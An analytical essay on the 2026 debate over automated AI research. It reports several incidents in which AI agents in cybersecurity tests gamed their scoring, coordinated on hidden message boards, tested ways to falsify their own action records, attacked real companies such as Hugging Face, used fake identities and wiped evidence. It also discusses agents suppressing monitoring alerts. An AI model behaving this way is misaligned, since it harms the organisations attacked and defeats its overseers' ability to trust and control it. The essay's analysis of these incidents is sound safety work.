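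### What outside reviewers made of Anthropic's risk report

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little danger of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had reason to play down the model's abilities so that it could keep selling the model, which is the opposite of the incentive critics suspected behind the June paper. Most of Anthropic's automatic tests had become too easy, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

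The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 45%, so sixteen such answers could not show that the risk was very low.

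Other features of the survey might have pushed the answers down. Staff read in its introduction that Anthropic would use the results to help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five people initially gave answers that implied a greater risk. Anthropic contacted them individually, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the others hard, but noted that people may give safer answers in a conversation with their employer than in a survey.

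The reviewers asked for a larger sample, neutral wording, and either an option such as "less than 1%" or the freedom to enter any percentage. They also wanted Anthropic to track measurements that could give earlier warning, including how efficiently its methods use computing power and how much it spends on the different inputs to research. They still accepted the report's conclusion, but largely for other reasons. METR had run its own tests, and Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science.

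The METR reviewers' most important objection was that Anthropic had treated the lack of full automation as enough to make the risk low. They argued that progress could still become very much faster if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the overall direction. This scenario resembles the second of the June paper's three futures, so METR had reached a similar view of the danger before Favaro and Clark published theirs. The argument also makes AI's poor results on research judgment less reassuring than they look, because those results mainly concern the last step towards full automation.

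The review had clear limits as outside scrutiny. It took METR from early March to late April, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it didn't and asked for no redactions. METR expected the company to correct the description of the survey, and removed that complaint from an updated version of the review. Still, an outside group had caught an error in a document about catastrophic risk, which partly answers critics who say that nobody checks Anthropic's figures.

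METR had much better access for the later assessment. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had suggested that a third party survey or interview Anthropic's staff about how much AI was helping them. Between August and October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held roughly 15 interviews and examined data on unreleased models. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models for the work.

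METR's assessment put Anthropic's recent pace at about twice its earlier one, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That makes wishful thinking an unlikely explanation for the result. Mowshowitz adds that anyone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump in ability followed by the old rate of progress. The unreleased models made that argument hard to sustain, but critics outside the company could not have known about them.

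In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) applied this evidence to the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, judging that the company had already passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". These outside reviewers were, if anything, more alarmed about the pace of research than Anthropic was in its own report. But METR (2026) still thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, although it found the model a substantial step up on checkable tasks.

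### Whether computing power would limit the loop

Even if models learned to run the whole research process, progress might be slow, because testing ideas about AI requires chips. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, and researchers at Epoch AI have made this argument against Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies how society could handle very rapid AI progress.

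The case for a fast loop assumes that the supply of chips stays fixed and only the software improves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that if better software halves the computing power an AI researcher needs, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, and they can look for the next improvement. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each further improvement takes more research.

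The outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Progress accelerates if doubling the total amount of research ever done more than doubles the software's efficiency, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, each doubling takes longer and the explosion isn't sustained. Forethought estimates that the efficiency of language models has been doubling about every six months, probably faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would mean that progress accelerates. The estimate comes from years in which computing power was also growing, so some of the gains attributed to research may have come from the additional computing power.

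How much that matters depends on whether extra researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a formula that combines labour *L* and computing power *K*:

progress = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can stand in for the other, and the halves are an assumption that both matter equally at the start. With *K* fixed at 1, the formula gives these results:

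| Value of ρ | Gain from 10 times the research labour | Gain from 100 times | Gain from unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 0 (as a limit) | 3.2 times | 10 times | No limit |

The first row is Amdahl's law with half the work sped up, so even perfect AI researchers, however many there were, could at most double the pace of progress. The last row is the formula behind Kwa's estimate for Anthropic's code, and it has no upper limit. The rows give fairly similar results at today's modest speed-ups, so it is hard to tell from present experience which one is right.

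Forethought accepts that limited chips for experiments and months-long training runs would slow the loop, but argues that software improvements also let experiments run on less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them as research proceeds. This argument is stronger if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, because a company can run only a few trials at a time on models as large as the best existing one. The failure of a weak-to-strong method on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests that small experiments can mislead.

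METR looked for such obstacles inside Anthropic and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. That counts against critics who expect the loop to stall immediately. But Anthropic was adding computing power throughout the period, so METR was not observing a fixed supply of chips. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out. It told METR that its redactions were aimed at information that could help other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to judge one of the most important findings in the assessment.

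### Whether data would limit it

A lack of training data is a separate constraint, and it may explain why research judgment has lagged. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that AI research consists of many skills that people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters. Much of that knowledge has never been written down, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has carried out, so models have no record of it to train on.

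Davidson replies that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less practice than a self-driving car needs, so a much more efficient way of learning must be possible. Once AI systems can do research, they might find it and could then learn new skills from simulated tasks and a small amount of human data. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, and Davidson expects the market to "find a way".

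Humans show that efficient learning is possible, but not how hard it is to invent. Relying on automated researchers to make the discovery that would make them good researchers is also somewhat circular. Reed suspects that even a very good automated researcher would be weakest at finding new paradigms. That suspicion is consistent with Epoch AI's October test, in which models came nowhere near a new human training method.

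Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for AI companies, and finds that human expertise is the main constraint on the business. To train models to resist a type of attack called prompt injection, for example, the company needs experts in breaking into AI systems, and the supply of them is limited. McIntyre told Transformer that companies that try to go too fast will "just produce slop". This supports Birhane's point about contractors.

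Sceptics may underrate the data that AI companies get from their own researchers, who now work through AI agents all day. The sessions record which experiments the researchers tried, what they gave up on and how things turned out. Anthropic has already used such sessions to test Claude's research judgment, and could in principle use many more to train it. Reed's doubts would still apply to the reasons that researchers never type. Even with far more ambitious recording, he expects that a company would need months of data to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that such delays would lengthen the process by several years.

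Davidson and Reed disagree mainly about timing, as Transformer observes. If Davidson is right, the world could change within months of a model learning to improve itself. Sceptics think it might take five years, twenty, or longer. The timing matters to the June paper's scenario of compounding misalignment because developers could examine each model before it built another if they had a year between generations, but would have to leave most of the checking to the models if they had only a week.

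## Whether models were slipping out of control: the incidents of July to September 2026

The June paper measures Claude's speed and skill but not control. Favaro and Clark reported how much code Claude wrote, how long a task it could finish and how often its suggestions beat a researcher's. They wrote only that there are "rare occurrences" of misalignment in today's models. They gave no rate, so readers could not tell whether misalignment was becoming more or less common with each new Claude model, although the fear that it "could compound" depends on this.

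Anthropic's system cards had described Claude models acting recklessly to finish a task, and in one case Mythos Preview searched for users' login details. In May, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) analysed 44 incidents of misalignment, about 25 of which involved deception. In one incident, taken from an Anthropic system card, an agent that had cheated on a problem widened a margin of error so that its answer would "look plausible" to human reviewers. METR also found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

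Favaro and Clark used none of this, so a critic could fairly object that the warning did not rest on it. Developers can catch an agent that disguises a bad answer. To argue from such faults to a loss of control of AI, Favaro and Clark needed to show that the faults were getting worse or harder to catch, and they did not try to. Anthropic also had not noticed the most relevant evidence in its possession. By 4 June, Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems at least twice, in January and in April.

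### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had got out of a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI then let two METR staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research spend six days at its offices examining the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) traced the attack to a test of hacking skill.

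OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to work in isolation. Each had to break into a piece of software by exploiting one particular flaw. In an estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test, that flaw can't be used to break in. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal system they all used. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off.

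The attack grew out of the cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer to any task in the test. They did not submit these answers because they assumed, in their written reasoning, that an AI scorer would read their records and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could establish, OpenAI was not using an AI scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the generated answers.

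The agents were well organised, though this was far from a machine rebellion. One with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were nearly out of budget for experiments that would probably keep those agents from passing, so that the rest could learn from the results. The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside the task, but more than 90% of those active on the message board at the time joined in.

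The investigators also found that at least a fifth of the agents in their dataset showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contain small, successful tests of a way to do it. In every case the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not a person. But people rely on the same records, so a method that worked on the scorer could mislead them too.

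OpenAI's monitoring did not end the attack. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. According to KQED, Hugging Face detected and dealt with the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests.

OpenAI set the dates for the inquiry and could redact anything that was not already public, though the investigators reported no unexplained redaction that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones the investigators had proposed in an earlier post. None covered whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but a much weaker guide to what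 they might do next.

### The incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude had entered the systems of three organisations. On 9 September Anthropic added the January incident, which its first search had missed. By then it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

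In all four incidents, Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the tests.

The models reacted differently to what they found. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as the fictional one, recognised that it was real, and attacked it because it assumed the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour and was installed by 15 outside systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it realised that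 its target was real. In the January case, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it knew about to be "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. Six weeks later it changed its mind, concluding that the models themselves had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away signs that their surroundings were real. It also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

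Experiments had changed the company's view. Staff restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence the models saw. When staff made it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model more often acknowledged that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier history were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system. The model could evidently interpret the signs correctly, but not while it was deep in the task. The research model's decision to stop also became less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most of its reruns.

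Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned task. Those findings do not cover a separate case from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In the Fortune column *‘Going rogue’*, Ahmed (2026) reports that agents running a Mythos model invented online identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, and that agents wiped evidence of their actions. The maintainer refused the code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) states that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain this case.

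Two more developers made similar admissions. CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed that one of its models hacked another company during testing. In September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

These disclosures still do not provide the rate that was missing from the June paper. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, whether or not it had any reason to try. When the company recreated a misconfigured test that could be solved only by going out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Calling such behavior "rare" may be accurate across all of a company's tests but badly misleading about the situations that matter.

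### The dispute over "going rogue"

People who already feared losing control of AI saw this as the evidence that the June paper had lacked. One of the three investigators, writing for the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" that might also be the last. The UK institute had never before seen such clear autonomy and deception in the real world without specific prompting. Models from several companies had now acted against real organisations, outside the limits their developers intended.

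Other experts thought this language excused the companies. Ahmed argues that words such as "rogue" and "escape" are convenient for AI developers because the public overlooks human responsibility if it thinks agents act by themselves. Abeba Birhane had made the same complaint about the June paper. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, told the BBC that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed also quotes Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business client and the user can each blame someone else.

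Security specialists made a more practical version of the argument. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar treats the OpenAI case as a containment failure that long-established security practice could have prevented. An analyst in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* thought it was unclear whether the models were really escaping on their own.

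OpenAI's record before the attack supports these critics. Its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and on 4 July their activity caused an outage in the system that carried the messages. OpenAI investigated, switched to a fresh copy of the system and approved new experiments on 7 July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents had a new message board by the following evening. Saying only that the agents went rogue leaves out OpenAI's decision to restart the tests.

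Seth's remark fairly summarised Anthropic's July account, the only one available when he made it. The remark does not fit OpenAI's agents, whose instructions limited them to one flaw in one program, or the British case, where nobody had asked for invented identities. If a model attacked real systems only because people had misinformed it, better information should have stopped it. In Anthropic's September experiments, this was largely true of Opus 4.7, which went ahead much less often when staff added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 did so only when given proof. The misconfigured test explains how Mythos 5 reached the internet, but only part of what the model did there.

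Seth also thinks that human-sounding language makes AI harder to control, and Anthropic's mistake in July supports him, because treating Claude like a person made it look safer than it was. The company believed Claude's statements about being in a simulation, much as it might have believed an honest employee, and excused the model on that basis. Anthropic also tested an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning, which included the same statements, was so persuasive.

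### Three degrees of lost control

Both sides use "loss of control" for events that differ greatly in severity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

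The term "loss of control" is often used much more loosely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that a chatbot that gets around a guardrail has technically caused a loss-of-control event. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* offers a scale of warning levels in which corrective measures stop working only at level 5, the highest.

Three degrees of severity are enough to sort the summer's incidents. A model exceeds the limits of a test when it affects systems that the testers meant to keep out of its reach, which can happen by mistake. It acts against its developer's wishes when it has good evidence that the developer would object and goes ahead anyway. People have lost control in the sense of the 2026 report only if they then cannot get it back, or can do so only by making enormous sacrifices.

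| Incident | Exceeded the test's limits | Acted against its developer's wishes | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, since their reasoning recognised the attack as out of scope | Many runs ended, and Hugging Face locked out the rest |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | Doubtful, since it took the real company for a permitted target | The runs ended |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Probably, since it discounted strong evidence of real harm | The public site's security systems removed the package |
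| Anthropic's research model | Yes | Doubtful, since it broke off once it recognised a real target | The model itself |
| Mythos agents in the UK test | Yes | Probably, since they used false identities and removed evidence | A maintainer refused the code |

All of these incidents reach the first degree, and the attack on Hugging Face clearly reaches the second. None reaches the third, because the models did not get beyond the reach of the people running them. In the three incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic found that Claude had not copied itself elsewhere. When Hugging Face cut off the last of OpenAI's agents, two of them wrote that their access had stopped working and that they would wait. By September a reporter could have defended AFP's line about "signs they could escape human control" as a description of the second degree, but not as a report that anyone had lost control for good.

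The first half of the official definition is harder to dismiss. For about two days in July, hundreds of agents attacked a company without any person's instructions and without OpenAI's knowledge. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August. Regaining control was easy, but neither company noticed an attack in time to stop it.

A strict definition is also awkward because by the time an event meets it, the evidence comes too late to be of much use. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) nonetheless adopts a strict definition, on the grounds that catastrophic cases need a different kind of response. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests avoiding this problem by tracking the abilities that would make control hard to regain, such as a model's ability to copy itself to other machines or resist shutdown. The summer's incidents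 show that some models will work around limits to finish a task, but they are much weaker evidence about whether a model could survive a determined attempt to switch it off.

The models in these incidents were taking cybersecurity tests, and they broke into real systems to try to pass them. None was building its successor. The incidents therefore confirm the first step of Favaro and Clark's scenario, that today's models are sometimes misaligned, and show that the consequences can be serious, but they do not show that misalignment grows as models build other models.

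The limited evidence of a trend is mildly encouraging. In the recreated test, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had generally declined across its released models, and that extra alignment training reduced it further. People can apparently correct some of these problems while they still control training. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so they could behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic's checks before release had also not revealed misalignment as severe as that of Mythos 5. A laboratory that left most of the checking to models would have to find such faults with less human help.

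The 2025 safety report describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee properly. Favaro and Clark feared something closer to this than to a break-in, and the Hugging Face inquiry was a small example of how it might begin. The agents had left so many records that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

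### Responsibility in law

Within weeks, state officials began asking who was to blame. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) joined counterparts from other states in a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena over what he called a complete lack of oversight. California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" systems as science fiction. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. At a press conference, he said, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

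Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has since published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards.

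Bonta agrees with Ahmed and Seth about responsibility but not about how dangerous the models are. He describes models that deceive their monitors and cheat on tasks, and cites the industry's pursuit of recursive self-improvement as a reason for stronger safeguards. He also points to OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If that report is accurate, it is more relevant to the June paper than the break-ins are, because models would help build their successors on a company's own systems.

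California Attorney General Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. His threshold for loss of control is much lower than the one in the International AI Safety Report, and he complains that OpenAI has refused to give details of all the incidents. Without those details, nobody outside the company can tell how many resembled the attack on Hugging Face and how many were trivial.

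In the case against OpenAI, Bonta notes that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The suit may therefore test whether a public warning increases a developer's legal exposure.

The European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the request as the first test of the EU's new powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites Euronews' report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission, which can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies'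 replies.

The EU's AI Act exempts research, which is a difficulty for the Commission because the incidents happened in tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. OpenAI might also struggle to present everything that happened as research, since a small share of the agents were running a model that it has released to the public. If the exemption holds, the Act will do little to regulate the stage of development at which all of these break-ins occurred.

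## Whether the warning was marketing: the pause proposal and Anthropic's conduct

Anthropic did not know about any of these break-ins on 4 June, so they cannot explain the timing of its public warning. Many critics thought the motive was financial. The company was about to sell shares, and it had offered to pause its work on terms that made an actual pause unlikely.

### The terms of the pause proposal

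Favaro and Clark asked only for the option of a pause, although headlines announced that Anthropic was calling for one. Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development while society and alignment research caught up. The Institute would study how developers could verify that their rivals had stopped. If systems for verifying this existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

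A pause would require several well-funded companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. Favaro and Clark expect cheating to be much harder to detect than in nuclear arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and its ingredients have many other uses. They add that whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. As their example of successful verification, they cite the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Tham points out that this treaty, which was monitored through surveillance and on-site inspections, collapsed in 2019 after years of mutual accusations. Favaro and Clark concede that such arrangements took decades to build and that "We don't have that long."

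A company could stop alone immediately, but in Anthropic's view this would do little except put another company in the lead. If that company was less careful, everyone might be less safe, and governments and the public would be no closer to deciding together what to do. Anthropic had used similar reasoning in February, when it dropped a pledge never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said then that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if the company stopped training while competitors continued, according to Nolan.

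The argument is reasonable, but acting on it left Anthropic with a much weaker commitment. Until February the company had a rule that could have forced it to stop alone, but by June it was offering to stop if its rivals did. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who adjudicates. They specify none of these, so nobody could accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise.

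### The case that it was self-serving

The week before the paper appeared, Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public for the first time. It had also just overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion.

Gary Marcus connected the pause proposal to Anthropic's flotation. Outlook Business quotes him as saying that the company wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take", and calling this an "incredible, cost-free piece of rhetoric". "Cost-free" was a fair description in June, because nothing would happen until Anthropic's rivals agreed and someone developed a way to check their compliance. Marcus had less basis for claiming that Anthropic didn't plan to pause.

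Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think the warning was "a genuine call to slow down". He said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to keep going at full speed. He also thought a pause was "literally impossible", because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree to it. But if a pause is impossible, Anthropic's failure to pause is little evidence of what Amodei wants. Until its rivals agreed to pause, a company that sincerely wanted a joint pause would behave the same way as one that only wanted credit for suggesting it.

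Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, criticized the industry as a whole, posting that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". A claim that every developer makes does little to set Anthropic apart, though it could still raise all of their valuations.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, had previously accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", which means shaping regulation so that it burdens competitors. Anthropic rejects the accusation. In June Sacks complained on X that the company compares AI to nuclear weapons and then races ahead with it: "you want the government to save us from... you". A pause would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals, although it would also benefit whichever company was ahead. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall was less critical, and thought the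 proposal less far-fetched than it would have seemed even recently, since several leading developers had been moving towards more thorough reviews of their models.

Sceptics also had a precedent. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a program that writes text, fearing that people would misuse it. OpenAI released the full version nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei and Clark both worked there at the time. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos Preview to the public because it was too good at finding flaws in software. That month the BBC reported that Sam Altman had used the phrase "fear-based marketing". Altman had a commercial interest too, since he runs OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival.

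GPT-2's developer worried too much about the model, but that does not mean the worry was fake. Mythos Preview is also a poor match for GPT-2, because within weeks it had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in some of the world's most important software, according to the June paper.

### The case that Anthropic meant it

The strongest testimony for Anthropic's sincerity comes from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in protest in September, accusing Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that AI developers sincerely fear their technology might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." He added that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and admit their fear in private. MacInnes quotes the passage in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*.

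*The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Coxon gave up money by resigning two months before his equity in Anthropic would have vested, or become his to keep. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating the company's value. His testimony is unusually relevant because it describes what people in the industry say when no investor is listening. However, he had been at Anthropic for only about four months, and even a perfect record of his colleagues' fears would be evidence only of what they believe, not of whether they are right.

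Two researchers who stayed at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Both have an interest in Anthropic's success, but saying publicly that the company does not know how to make its future product safe is an unlikely way to market it. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards, also saw a meaningful risk. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the episode as a "doom loop".

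In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls working on AI's risks as early as 2016, well before Anthropic existed. A wish to sell shares in 2026 might explain why the company published its warning in June, but not why Amodei had held the belief behind it for a decade.

In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls the warning marketing, though he does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger speak in good faith. He uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that both relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour argues that a machine that could destroy humanity sounds worth enormous investment, and that the fear of careless people building it gives careful people a reason to build it first. This argument doesn't depend on anyone lying, so proving Coxon's sincerity would not refute it. But it also means that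 the charge of marketing does not accuse anyone of dishonesty, and a sincere warning that helps the company may still be correct.

Seymour separately argues that the warning is wrong. He writes that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. In his account, researchers describe models as having goals because this helps predict their behaviour, then slip into treating those goals as real causes that could give rise to new ones, such as avoiding being switched off. His caution about language is fair, but the attack on Hugging Face makes it less reassuring. OpenAI's agents broke into the company because doing so seemed useful for passing a test, and Hugging Face had to lock them out whether or not they had goals in a philosophical sense.

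Philip Ball makes a related argument about expertise in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He says technology companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose inventions nobody else can understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. He is dismayed that so few journalists asked why people who make AI should know best what it will do. They should have asked, because training models does not make anyone good at forecasting extinction, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment not based on any measurement.

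Ball's explanation of the insiders' sincerity is less convincing, because it could account for any fear an insider expressed, including a justified one. It also fits some people poorly, such as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that made modern AI possible and left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Ball notes that Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

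### How much a motive should count

The sceptics' argument is at its weakest when it goes straight from "Anthropic had a reason to say this" to "it isn't true". Companies with something to sell sometimes tell the truth, and a real danger would have given Anthropic a reason to publish in June as well. But readers are right to discount a claim from an interested party, and probability theory gives a way to work out by how much:

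odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 4. A disinterested company would issue a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. Its warning multiplies the odds by eight and should raise the reader's estimate to 67%. A company with shares to sell might issue the warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 60% of the time if it weren't. Its warning multiplies the odds by only 1.5 and should raise the estimate to 27%.

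The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for other numbers. A motive for giving a warning can reduce its value as evidence almost to nothing, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. Some critics seem to assume it does when they treat the IPO as a refutation.

The discount also applies unevenly to the June paper. It should be heaviest for figures that only Anthropic can check, such as the success rates from its staff's private sessions. It barely applies to METR's time horizons, because METR makes its own measurements and has no shares to sell. METR's October assessment falls in between, since Anthropic supplied the data and redacted some of it.

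Statements that work against a company's interest deserve extra weight for the same reason. Anthropic disclosed, while its flotation was under way, that Mythos 5 showed no dramatic compounding. A company that cared only about exciting investors could have withheld that. But Anthropic put this finding in a long technical document and the warning in an essay that newspapers around the world reported, and choosing which true things to make prominent is a large part of marketing.

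### Whether fear sells shares

Critics who call the warning marketing assume that frightening people helped Anthropic, which is far from obvious. A technology that could soon improve itself might impress investors, but they might also expect a frightening technology to attract regulation and lawsuits. Customers might prefer another supplier if Anthropic's staff talk about human extinction.

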